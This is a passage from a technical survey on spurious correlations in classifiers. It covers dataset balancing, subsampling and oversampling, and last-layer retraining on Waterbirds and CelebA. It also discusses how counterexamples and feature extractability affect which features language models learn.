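Generated data can't always make up for a lack of real data. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 generated medical images, balanced across patient groups, to real training sets of different sizes. With all 58,499 real images, the classifier's average score across ten groups rose from 0.78 to 0.85 and its score for the worst group rose from 0.17 to 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With only 500 real images, adding the generated images made the classifier worse, because the differences between generated and real images outweighed the small amount of real data.

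Checking the edits can also take a lot of work, because some methods require a person to judge each edited image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reduces this to one decision for each direction of change, such as a change of background, and applies that decision to all the images edited in that direction.

For text, a program can do part of the checking. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposes superficial cues, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. A minimal edit, generated with another prompt, then removes the cue. The program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. If the edits change a classifier's predictions, the classifier uses that cue.

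The edited texts are used only for testing, not training. The same code sorts the original texts into groups, and the classifier's last layer is retrained on the balanced groups. On CivilComments, this matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of a method that uses human labels for the groups.

### Failed interventions and wrong arrows

Sreekumar and Boddeti expect RepLIn to remain useful when an imperfect intervention leaves B partly dependent on A, but they did not test this. The two-input linear model gives a rough idea of how failed interventions affect source balancing. If 40% of the interventions fail and leave B equal to A, those examples are effectively observational, so the true weight of observational data under source balancing is 0.7 instead of 0.5. With s = 1, the spurious weight rises from 0.133 to 0.199. Training on the supposedly interventional data alone would still leave it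 at 0.104.

The penalty also pushes the model away from accurate features when A and B are still related after the intervention, because accurate features for A and B should then be related too.

Errors in the causal graph can also cause errors in RepLIn. Sreekumar and Boddeti consider a graph in which an arrow from a cause to the intervened variable is mistakenly reversed, so RepLIn omits a penalty it should apply. The opposite mistake could be worse. If B really causes A, setting B does not make them independent, and a penalty based on the wrong graph would remove genuine information. Source balancing avoids both mistakes because it does not use the graph.

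### Conditions for balancing to work

Even a correct record of the spurious feature does not guarantee that balancing will work. Schrouff and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for joint balancing. They divide the input into a core part, which has no causal connection to the spurious feature Z, and the rest. In the original data:

- once Z is known, the rest of the input must contain no further information about the label or the core part;
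- once the label is known, the core part must contain no further information about Z.

If both conditions hold, the best model for the balanced data uses only the core part and remains the best when the link between the label and Z changes. The digits with a band of coloured noise meet both. Adding the green cross violates the first, because the cross is related to the digit in a way the colour does not account for.

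The first condition also fails when the label and the spurious feature jointly determine part of the input. In another version of the digit task, the noise had one colour if the digit was high or Z was 1, and a second colour otherwise. Balancing made the digit independent of Z, but the second colour still appeared only with low digits. The network reached 67% accuracy on data without this connection, but 0% on the worst group.

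The second condition usually fails when the input causes the label, as with reviews and their helpfulness ratings. Schrouff and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, adding a spurious feature by changing the spelling of common words. A hidden factor linked the spelling to the helpfulness rating. Among reviews with the same rating, text and spelling are then related: if a poor review has a good rating, the hidden factor is more likely to be the reason. After balancing, the distribution of the core part given Z is

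Q(core | Z) = Σ P(core | Z, y) · P(y), summed over the labels y

which in general still depends on Z, although core and Z were independent before. Balancing did make the classifier more robust. Without the spurious link, worst-group accuracy was 40%, compared with 9% when only the classes were balanced. But an independence penalty worked better on the original data than on the balanced data, where it removed useful information along with the spurious.

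This may also be relevant to CivilComments, where people read the comments and then rated their toxicity, so the text causes the label there too. Choosing comments to make toxicity independent of "female" could create a new relationship between "female" and the wording that makes a comment toxic. The penalty would then suppress some of that wording, which would fit the loss of observational accuracy without any interventional gain at low β. Sreekumar and Boddeti did not test this explanation.

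CelebA may also contain unidentified correlations between attributes. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair, which about half of the women in the collection have but only 7% of the men. Balancing hair colour against gender raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still far below the overall accuracy of 84%. Starting from a network pretrained on other photographs raised it only to 73%. An independence penalty on the unbalanced photographs lowered it to 15%, which led the team to suspect that another attribute was also related to hair colour. The simulated interventions on gender would not remove any similar correlation between smiling and a third attribute.

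## Bird and face photographs with rare groups

Edited and generated images can leave traces that a network learns to recognise. The rare examples already present in a dataset avoid this problem. Nobody intervened to produce them, but the resampling works in the same way. Much of the evidence comes from two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, this time with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the group sizes:

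| Group | Training | Share of training set | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
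| Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |

The Waterbirds training set contains 240 counterexamples, about as many as 480 interventional images would include if a fair coin decided each background. The set is therefore comparable to one in which 10% of the images are interventional. In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, as if a coin toss had decided the background.

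The correlation in CelebA is more lopsided. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, lower shares than in the experiment by Schrouff and colleagues. Gender alone predicts hair colour poorly, since most women are not blond either. But a network that never classifies a man as blond misclassifies only 0.9% of the training photographs as a result. The test set has the same imbalance and contains only 180 blond men, so a worst-group accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2.7 points.

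### Larger networks, more errors on rare groups

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tests how increasing a model's size affects the rare groups. On CelebA, the researchers trained ten-layer networks, small by current standards, and varied the width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they trained only a linear classifier, using 1 to 10,000 random combinations of the outputs of a fixed, pretrained network. They weighted the loss so that every group counted equally.

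Larger models had a lower average error but a higher worst-group error. On CelebA, the narrowest network was wrong on 25.6% of the worst group, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data were wrong on more than 60%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while models that fitted all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

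Subsampling reversed the trend, so larger models did better on the rare groups too. A large CelebA network trained on equal groups had a worst-group error of 15.1%, despite using only 3.4% of the photographs. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's 11.3%. The figures have no error bars, so they may be from single runs. The 10-point gap on CelebA is probably not due to chance, but small differences between model sizes may be.

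### Memorising the exceptions

The large networks correctly classified every blond man in the training set but misclassified most of those in new photographs. They must therefore have fitted the training photographs using details that do not carry over to other pictures.

Waterbirds shows why this can happen. A network that can fit every training image could predict from the background, which gives the right label for 4,555 images, and memorise the other 240. It could also predict from the bird and memorise only the images in which the bird is hard to identify. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training tends towards the solution with the fewest memorised examples. If the bird is misleading in a fraction e of the images, predicting from the bird leaves 4,795·e images to memorise, so predicting from the background requires less memorisation when e is above 5%.

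Drawing the rare images more often does not change this count, because a network has to memorise each image only once. Subsampling changes it by leaving 56 images in each group, so that the background is misleading in 112 of 224 images. Predicting from the background then takes less memorisation only if the bird is misleading in more than half of the images.

For a linear classifier, Sagawa and colleagues turn this account into a proof. The inputs are a core feature, a spurious feature and a large number N of noise features. To memorise an example, the classifier adds a multiple of that example's noise pattern to its weights. When N is large, the noise patterns of different examples are almost perpendicular, so this changes the output for that example and hardly any other. Each memorised example adds about the same amount to the sum of the squared weights:

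predicting from the spurious feature: at most a + b · (number of minority examples)

predicting from the core feature: at least c · (number of all examples)

The constants a, b and c depend on the noise. If several classifiers fit all the training data, training leads to the one with the smallest weights for a given margin. When the minority is small enough, that classifier uses the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is at least 2/3 for large N if the minority is at most one example in 2,001 and the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one. With no noise features and a reweighted loss, the worst-group error can be below 1/4.

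This argument depends on noise in the core feature. In simulations with 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority, and a core feature 100 times as noisy as the spurious one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did better than small ones when the groups were equal in size or when the spurious feature was noisier than the core feature. The results on overlapping clusters fit this pattern, since the core feature was noisy there and larger networks did worse.

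### Loss weights on separable data

Memorisation also explains why a larger loss weight on the rare examples can have almost no effect. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the training data without error. Let mᵢ be its output for example i, counted as positive if the answer is right. When the output is large, the usual logistic loss is close to e^(−mᵢ). If example i has a loss weight of wᵢ and all the classifier's own weights grow by a factor c, the loss becomes

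wᵢ · e^(−c·mᵢ) = e^(−(c·mᵢ − ln wᵢ))

The loss weight thus has the same effect as subtracting ln wᵢ from the output. A waterbird on land has a weight of about 62 relative to a landbird on land, and ln 62 is 4.1. This difference is large when outputs are around 5, but hardly matters once they reach 100. On separable data, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing c, so the outputs keep growing. The boundary therefore approaches the maximum-margin boundary whatever the loss weights are. Drawing the rare examples more often leads to the same boundary, because on average it has the same effect as weighting their loss.

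Early stopping ends training while the subtraction still matters. A penalty on large weights keeps c from growing, and a strong penalty also prevents the model from fitting every example. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1, the worst-group error of large reweighted networks on CelebA fell substantially, but the average error rose. A small network still did best on worst-group error. Subsampled models did well at most penalty settings.

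### Subsampling against oversampling

Idrissi and colleagues tested whether these simple remedies could compete with more elaborate ones by comparing seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. For the photographs, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, running each combination five times. They picked the settings and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

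| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 |
| Subsampling to equal classes | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 |
| Oversampling to equal classes | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
| Oversampling to equal groups | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 |
| GroupDRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |

Group balancing did about as well as GroupDRO on both datasets. Its two forms differed by at most 1.5 points, which is too little to tell them apart with five runs each. Subsampling to equal classes did worst on Waterbirds, probably because it discards rare examples along with common ones. It keeps all the waterbirds but only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

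Oversampling needed more careful tuning than subsampling. Without early stopping or a strong weight penalty, average worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 12 points with group oversampling and 1.5 points with group subsampling. On Waterbirds, the best oversampling runs stopped after 3 of the 360 available epochs, and the best subsampling runs stopped after about 175.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that oversampling with early stopping is a kind of subsampling, because the network is never trained on many of the majority examples. This is plausible for Waterbirds. In three epochs of balanced draws, each waterbird on land is drawn about 64 times, while more than a third of the landbirds on land are never drawn. The explanation is less convincing for CelebA. They state that the best run had used only 44% of the majority photographs, but by their own formula this is the share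 after one epoch. The best runs stopped after about six epochs, by which time they would have used 97%.

### Group labels for choosing a model

Plain ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds in these experiments, compared with 60.0% in the 2019 paper that introduced the dataset. The training objective was the same, so the most likely reason for the gap is the search over settings and stopping points.

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this search depends on group labels. When they chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group test accuracy across the four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, and by 15.6 points for plain ERM. Using the labels in training as well, for group balancing or GroupDRO, added only 5 to 7 points over plain ERM. They conclude that group labels matter most for choosing a model.

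Average accuracy is a poor criterion because the rare groups contribute so little to it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a network tested on data with the same proportions could misclassify all of them and still have an average accuracy of almost 99%. Researchers who describe a method as using "no group labels" therefore often mean that the training set has none, but they still used group labels to choose the settings.

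### When discarding data helps

Discarding most of the data to equalise the groups lowers average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' subsampled CelebA network had an average error of 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for their best network trained by plain ERM on all the data.

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain when discarding data helps the rare groups. Like Sagawa and colleagues, they analyse the maximum-margin classifier on separable data. Its boundary depends only on the outermost examples of each class, and therefore on how far each group's examples spread from their centre.

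If the features follow a normal distribution, a larger sample extends further from its centre. In any one direction, the furthest of 1,057 waterbirds on water would typically be about 3.3 standard deviations from the group's centre, and the furthest of 56 waterbirds on land only about 2.3. If the two centres are less than about one standard deviation apart, the common examples completely surround the rare ones. No rare example is then on the outside of its class, and the boundary is the same as it would be without them. Giving the rare examples extra weight does not move them outwards, but discarding enough common examples makes both groups extend equally far from their centres.

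If the features follow a uniform distribution, which has hard limits, both groups soon fill the same range. The classifier then uses only the core feature, even with unequal groups, and subsampling does not help. Subsampling therefore helps most when the data have long tails and the spurious feature separates the groups only slightly.

To check this on photographs, Chaudhuri and colleagues retrained the final classifier of a trained ResNet-50 on groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they reduced the network's 2,048 features to the four combinations that varied most. A classifier with only four inputs has little capacity to memorise thousands of images, so memorisation in the final layer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The features did have tails, though Chaudhuri and colleagues claim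 only that this might contribute to the success of subsampling.

### Retraining only the last layer

This check used deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) describe in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They first train a network by plain ERM on all the data. They then freeze every layer except the last, which combines the learned features into an answer, and train a new last layer on a small set with groups of equal size.

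The balanced set came from the validation data. It contained as many images from each group as the smallest group had, for a total of 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. Averaging the classifiers from ten such sets, drawn at random, made use of more of the data.

They also tried balanced sets drawn from the training data, with 224 images for Waterbirds and 5,548 for CelebA. In one version, the network had already seen the rare groups in the first stage. In another, they left the rare groups out of the first stage and used them only to retrain the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

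| First stage | Balanced data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | None | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| All training data | From the validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| All training data | From the training set | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| Training data without the rare groups | None | 31.9 | 21.7 |
| Training data without the rare groups | From the training set | 89.9 | 89.0 |

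On CelebA, retraining the last layer on the same 1,387 photographs of blond men helped much more when the network had not already trained on them. A network that has memorised photographs gives them features that new photographs of the same kind do not have, so a last layer trained on those features is less accurate on new faces. Plots of the Waterbirds features showed such a shift, although holding the rare birds back for the last layer made no difference to accuracy there. These results suggest that someone with few interventional examples might benefit from using them only for the last layer.

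The last layer can also memorise examples, because it has 2,048 inputs and, on Waterbirds, only about 500 images to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore added a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%.

As accuracy on rare groups improved, average accuracy again fell. With balanced validation data, average accuracy dropped from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

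### Had the network learned the core feature?

A last layer can only use information from the earlier layers, so its success implies that the networks had learned to recognise the birds and the hair colour, even though their answers relied partly on the spurious feature.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on data with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 38.4% and 94% respectively. Training on grey backgrounds from the start gave only a slightly higher score, 95.5%.

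However, all of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds. Without this pretraining, ERM got only 6.9% of the worst Waterbirds group right, and retraining the last layer raised this to 53.9%. Features from ImageNet with no further training on Waterbirds gave 88.7%. Most of the ability to recognise the birds therefore came from the pretraining.

The result was the opposite on CelebA, where retraining the last layer gave 85.0% without pretraining and 73.1% with ImageNet features alone. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to dataset size, since the 4,795 bird images are too few to learn good features from scratch, while CelebA's 162,770 are enough.

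A strong correlation can also make the core feature harder to learn. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on digits in five classes, each with its own typical colour, and tested them on digits of random colour. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Share of training digits in the typical colour | Plain ERM, worst group | After retraining the last layer |
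|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Plain ERM scored 94.5% when the training colours were random. A network with a worst-group accuracy of zero may therefore still have learned something about the core feature. But at correlations of 99.5% and above, the network lacks some of this information, and a new last layer cannot restore it.

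The difficulty of the core feature also matters. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the spurious feature and a harder picture below as the core feature. When the two always agreed in training, a new last layer could still recover the core feature if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or a truck. At a correlation of 99%, it recovered every type of core feature almost as well as possible. Shah and colleagues had found that networks ignore complex features in such images, but they tested only a perfect correlation and examined only the networks' predictions.

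### Last-layer retraining with fewer labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar tested whether the data for the last layer need equal groups or only equal classes. The Waterbirds validation set already has each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so balancing its classes also balances its groups. Worst-group accuracy there was 92.6% with equal classes and 92.4% with equal groups. The CelebA validation set keeps the correlation, and worst-group accuracy was only 73.7% with equal classes, compared with 87.0% with equal groups. All figures are averages over three runs.

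They then looked for rare examples without using group labels. On held-out data, they compared the fully trained network's predictions with those of an earlier snapshot of it. Rare groups were overrepresented among the examples where the two disagreed. Adjusting the last layer on these examples gave 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. The method needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, though they still used some group labels to choose the settings.

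LaBonte and colleagues also found an improvement that needs no extra data or group labels. They split the training set in two, trained the network on one part and retrained the last layer on the other with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with ordinary class-balanced training on the whole set. They describe this result as unexplained, since both parts have the same group imbalance. Part of the reason may be that the network's features differ between new examples and those it has memorised.

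Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve performance on the worst group but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) balance groups that they infer from the network's features. They average the features of each class and look for examples that are closer to another class's average than to their own. These examples probably belong to a rare group. To estimate where a class would be centred if its groups were equal in size, they take the midpoint between the average of these examples and the average of the rest of the class. They rescale the features to bring all examples of the class closer to this point, then retrain the last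 layer with equal weight on the inferred groups.

Over ten seeds, worst-group accuracy averaged 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for plain ERM. The method uses no group labels, but it uses the validation images, which gives it the same advantage on Waterbirds as last-layer retraining. On a chest X-ray dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, close to the 74.5% that GroupDRO reached with group labels. Li and colleagues do not report the spread across seeds for the X-ray results. They note that the method may not work when the spurious feature is weak, because the rare examples then do not stand out.

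The best Waterbirds results have changed little since 2022. Retraining the last layer gave 92.9% in 2022, the disagreement method gave 93.0% in 2023, and the generated backgrounds of Yadav, Sharma and Yadav gave 92.5% in 2026. There is not much room for improvement, since even a network trained and tested on birds without backgrounds scored 95.5%, and some of the dataset's labels are wrong.

These figures probably overstate what the methods can do on a new problem. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. If it had the same proportions as the training set, it would have about 14, and a single image would change the measured accuracy for this group by 7 points.

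The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested several methods under these harder conditions in 2026. Training data were scarce, the spurious correlation was very strong, and it was just as strong in the validation set. In one task, the label was whether a celebrity was smiling, and the spurious feature was how bold a watermark was. The validation set had so few minority examples that choosing models and settings became unreliable. An automated tool for finding the groups also performed poorly when the features were complex or the imbalance was severe.

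Last-layer retraining and GroupDRO generally did worse in this study than methods that first analyse what the network responds to. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method. It adds edited images to the training set as new counterexamples, instead of repeating the few that exist.

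## Counterexamples in language tasks

Waterbirds and CelebA contain a fixed set of rare examples, so researchers can sample them more often but cannot easily add new ones. With artificial text, they can choose how many counterexamples to add, which kind to add, and how hard the core feature is to learn.

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) varied all three in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (NLP is natural language processing). In place of sentences they used sequences of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The label was 1 if a sequence had the core feature, such as two equal numbers side by side, and 0 otherwise. The spurious feature was a 2 anywhere in the sequence. They started with 200,000 training sequences, half with both features and half with neither, so the 2 predicted the label perfectly. They then added two kinds of counterexample:

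- A spurious-only counterexample contains a 2 but lacks the core feature, and its label is 0.
- A core-only counterexample has the core feature but no 2, and its label is 1.

They added between 0 and 100,000 of each kind, in 100 combinations. With four core features and usually three runs per combination, this produced 1,191 trained networks. Each had about 13 million weights, was not pretrained, and read the sequence one number at a time. The test sequences used a different vocabulary, so memorising which numbers had appeared together in training did not help.

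If a fair coin decides whether each example has the spurious feature, the interventional data contain both spurious-only and core-only counterexamples, in equal numbers when the two labels are equally common. Data augmentation for real text often supplies only one kind. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the spurious feature is that the two share most of their words. A template can produce thousands of spurious-only pairs, in which the sentences share most of their words but the second doesn't follow from the first, such as "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer". Core-only pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first but shares few words with it, probably need a human writer. Jha and colleagues describe most recent work on augmentation as using spurious-only examples.

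### Description length

Jha and colleagues ranked the core features by difficulty using description length, a measure from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs. If the labels follow a pattern that is easy to learn, the receiver can soon predict most of them, so the sender needs few bits.

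The sender and receiver first agree on a network and a way to train it. They then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any prediction, at a cost of log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both train identical networks on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the help of the network's predictions. A label to which the network gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.01 bits at p = 0.99, 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 6.6 bits at p = 0.01.
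4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until all the labels have arrived.

If the first block has t₁ labels, the total is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where the sum covers all later labels. Some of these bits would be necessary even if the receiver had the fully trained network from the start. The rest are the cost of learning the rule.

| Core feature | Example (shortened) | Bits with the trained network | Extra bits for learning the rule |
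|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 anywhere | 2 4 11 1 4 | 12 | 280 |
| First two numbers equal | 2 2 11 12 4 | 300 | 80,000 |
| First and last numbers equal | 2 4 11 12 2 | 330 | 120,000 |
| Two equal neighbours anywhere | 11 12 2 2 4 | 580 | 250,000 |

The easiest feature only requires the network to recognise one symbol. For the others it has to compare two numbers, whatever they are.

Accuracy alone can give the wrong ranking. Voita and Titov trained two classifiers on the lowest layer of a pretrained language model, one to predict each word's part of speech and the other to predict a tag they had assigned to the word at random. The random-tag classifier was more accurate, at 96.3% against 93.7%. But the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the parts of speech only 173,000, because random tags have to be memorised word by word.

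Description length is also an imperfect measure. Sending 200,000 binary labels without any prediction takes 200,000 bits, which is less than the figure for equal neighbours. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, attribute such figures to overfitting, where a network trained on a small early block makes confident wrong predictions about the next one, and each wrong prediction adds many bits. In their own measurements with a similar network, equal neighbours took 242,000 bits and equal first and last numbers took 398,000, which reversed the order of the two hardest features. The gap between the easiest feature and the other three is far too large for these problems to matter.

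### From one in 10,000 to equal numbers

Jha and colleagues measured the mutual information between each feature and the network's answers. It is 0 if the feature gives no information about the answer and about 1 bit if the feature determines it.

For the easiest core feature, 10 spurious-only counterexamples were enough against 100,000 sequences with both features. This result averages over runs with different numbers of core-only examples, but Lovering and colleagues later got a similar one with no core-only examples. Their networks learned the easiest feature without error at the smallest nonzero share of counterexamples they tried, 0.1% of the training set, or 200 examples.

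For equal neighbours, even 100,000 spurious-only counterexamples were not enough, although this matched the number of sequences with both features. The networks stopped relying on the 2, but their answers depended on the core feature much less than they should have. They succeeded only in runs that also had a very large number of core-only examples.

In a regression over all the runs, each kind of counterexample improved accuracy only on test sequences of its own kind. More spurious-only examples raised accuracy on spurious-only sequences (a coefficient of 0.37) but had no detectable effect on core-only ones (0.03). More core-only examples raised accuracy on core-only sequences (0.46) and slightly lowered it on spurious-only ones (−0.14). When Jha and colleagues analysed the features separately, both kinds of counterexample helped with both kinds of test sequence for the easier features,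 but three to five times as much with their own kind. For the equal-neighbours feature, spurious-only examples gave no benefit on core-only sequences. Adding spurious-only examples and then testing only on spurious-only sequences will therefore overestimate the model's robustness.

### Inferring the rule from four accuracies

Testing a network on the four kinds of sequence can show which rule it is using. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each simple rule.

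| The network answers 1 | Both features | Neither | Spurious-only | Core-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if there is a 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| always | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| never | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| if there is a 2 and the core feature | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| if there is a 2 or the core feature | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| if there is the core feature | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A network may also mix these rules. Suppose it uses only the 2, and answers 1 with probability p when there is a 2 and q when there is none. Its accuracy is then p on sequences with both features and 1 − p on spurious-only ones, which add up to 100%. Its accuracy is q on core-only sequences and 1 − q on sequences with neither feature, which also add up to 100%. If either sum is above 100%, the network must be using something besides the 2.

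Without counterexamples, the networks followed the first rule in the table. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 core-only examples, or 1% of the original training set, accuracy rose on core-only sequences and on those with both features, but stayed flat or fell on the other two kinds. The changes within each pair cancelled out, so the networks had not begun to use the core feature. Jha and colleagues interpret this as a shift from answering 0 towards answering 1 when there is no 2, which is a different rule based on the same spurious feature. All four accuracies rose together only with more counterexamples.

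A network that fitted its training data cannot have switched completely. With 2,000 core-only examples and 100,000 sequences with neither feature, only 2% of the training sequences without a 2 have the label 1. Jha and colleagues suggest that at about this level the networks learn something that works on the training data but not on new sequences, such as particular pairs of numbers. Such a network would give unreliable answers on the test vocabulary, which could produce this kind of partial shift. In the same range, adding spurious-only examples sometimes made the results worse.

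Adding many spurious-only examples led to another incomplete rule. For the two hardest features, the networks reached perfect accuracy on three kinds of sequence but never did well on core-only sequences. A network that answers 1 only if it finds both the core feature and a 2 would produce these results.

That rule makes no errors on a training set without core-only examples, so resampling has no errors to give more weight to and cannot correct it. Likewise, if the training set has core-only but no spurious-only examples, a rule that answers 1 when either feature is present makes no training errors. For equal neighbours, when there were at most 10 core-only examples, no number of spurious-only examples changed the accuracy on core-only sequences.

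CelebA has a similar imbalance. If the label is blond hair and the spurious feature is being a woman, the training set has 71,629 spurious-only examples (women who are not blond) and only 1,387 core-only ones (blond men). Blond men are also the group on which networks do worst. Counting all counterexamples together would hide the shortage of blond men.

Jha and colleagues always started with 200,000 sequences, so they could not tell whether the threshold of 2,000 counterexamples is an absolute number or a percentage of the data. They also used only one spurious feature and a network without pretraining.

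### Predicting which feature a pretrained model will use

Lovering and colleagues applied these ideas to pretrained language models that had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For example, "ever" needs a suitable negative context. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, though both contain a negation word. The core feature is whether the context allows "ever", and the spurious feature is whether the sentence contains a negation word.

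There were 20 such pairs of features. For each, the initial training set had 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. The evidence against the spurious feature was the share of spurious-only examples in training, which ranged from 0 to 50%. Extractability, or how easily a model can pick out a feature, was measured by description length. The relative extractability of the core feature is

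description length of the spurious feature / description length of the core feature

so a value above 1 means that the core feature is easier to extract.

For each pair, the researchers looked for the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model's F-score, a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases, exceeded 0.99. This share tended to be smaller when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. Across four pretrained language models, the rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. T5 could learn to use the core feature without any counterexamples if that feature was easier to extract than the spurious one.

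These correlations come from only 20 pairs per model and a few widely spaced shares. For RoBERTa, the description length of the spurious feature alone predicted the result almost as well as the ratio, with a correlation of −0.73. Lovering and colleagues also note that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. One could test this by first training a model on another task that makes the core feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples.

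Their test sentences had both features, neither, or only the spurious one, because grammatical sentences with only the core feature were often hard to generate. A model that required both features would therefore have scored perfectly. The results show how many counterexamples a model needs to stop relying on the spurious feature alone, but not how many it needs to rely only on the core feature.

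### How pretraining changes the difficulty

Pretraining can make a difficult task easy because difficulty depends on what a model can already extract from its input. A network that starts from random weights has to learn to identify nouns, verbs and their relations before it can learn an agreement rule. A pretrained model may already represent these, so learning the same rule takes only a small adjustment. WINDMILL would become easy in the same way if the network received each point's blade number along with its coordinates.

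The description lengths support this. The core features in the grammar tasks took between 93 and 443 bits with BERT, but between 946 and 5,872 bits with a network that had pretrained word vectors and had to learn from scratch how words combine. Even when Lovering and colleagues tested the core feature in isolation, that network solved only 11 of the 20 tasks, while BERT and T5 solved all of them.

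Pretraining also makes spurious features easier to extract, so it helps only if the core feature gains more. It cannot supply information missing from the input. If the core feature is too noisy for an error-free rule, the task stays impossible, although pretraining may help a model use the available information better.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how the need for counterexamples changes with the amount of pretraining. They trained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, trained on about 30 billion. Each model then learned 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature, such as an irregular past verb, appeared together with a surface feature, such as each word being capitalized. Up to 1% of the 10,000 training sentences were counterexamples, some with only the grammatical feature and others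 with only the surface feature.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to take over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Above 1%, if at all |
| 10 million | 0.3% to 1% |
| 100 million | 0.3% to 1% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

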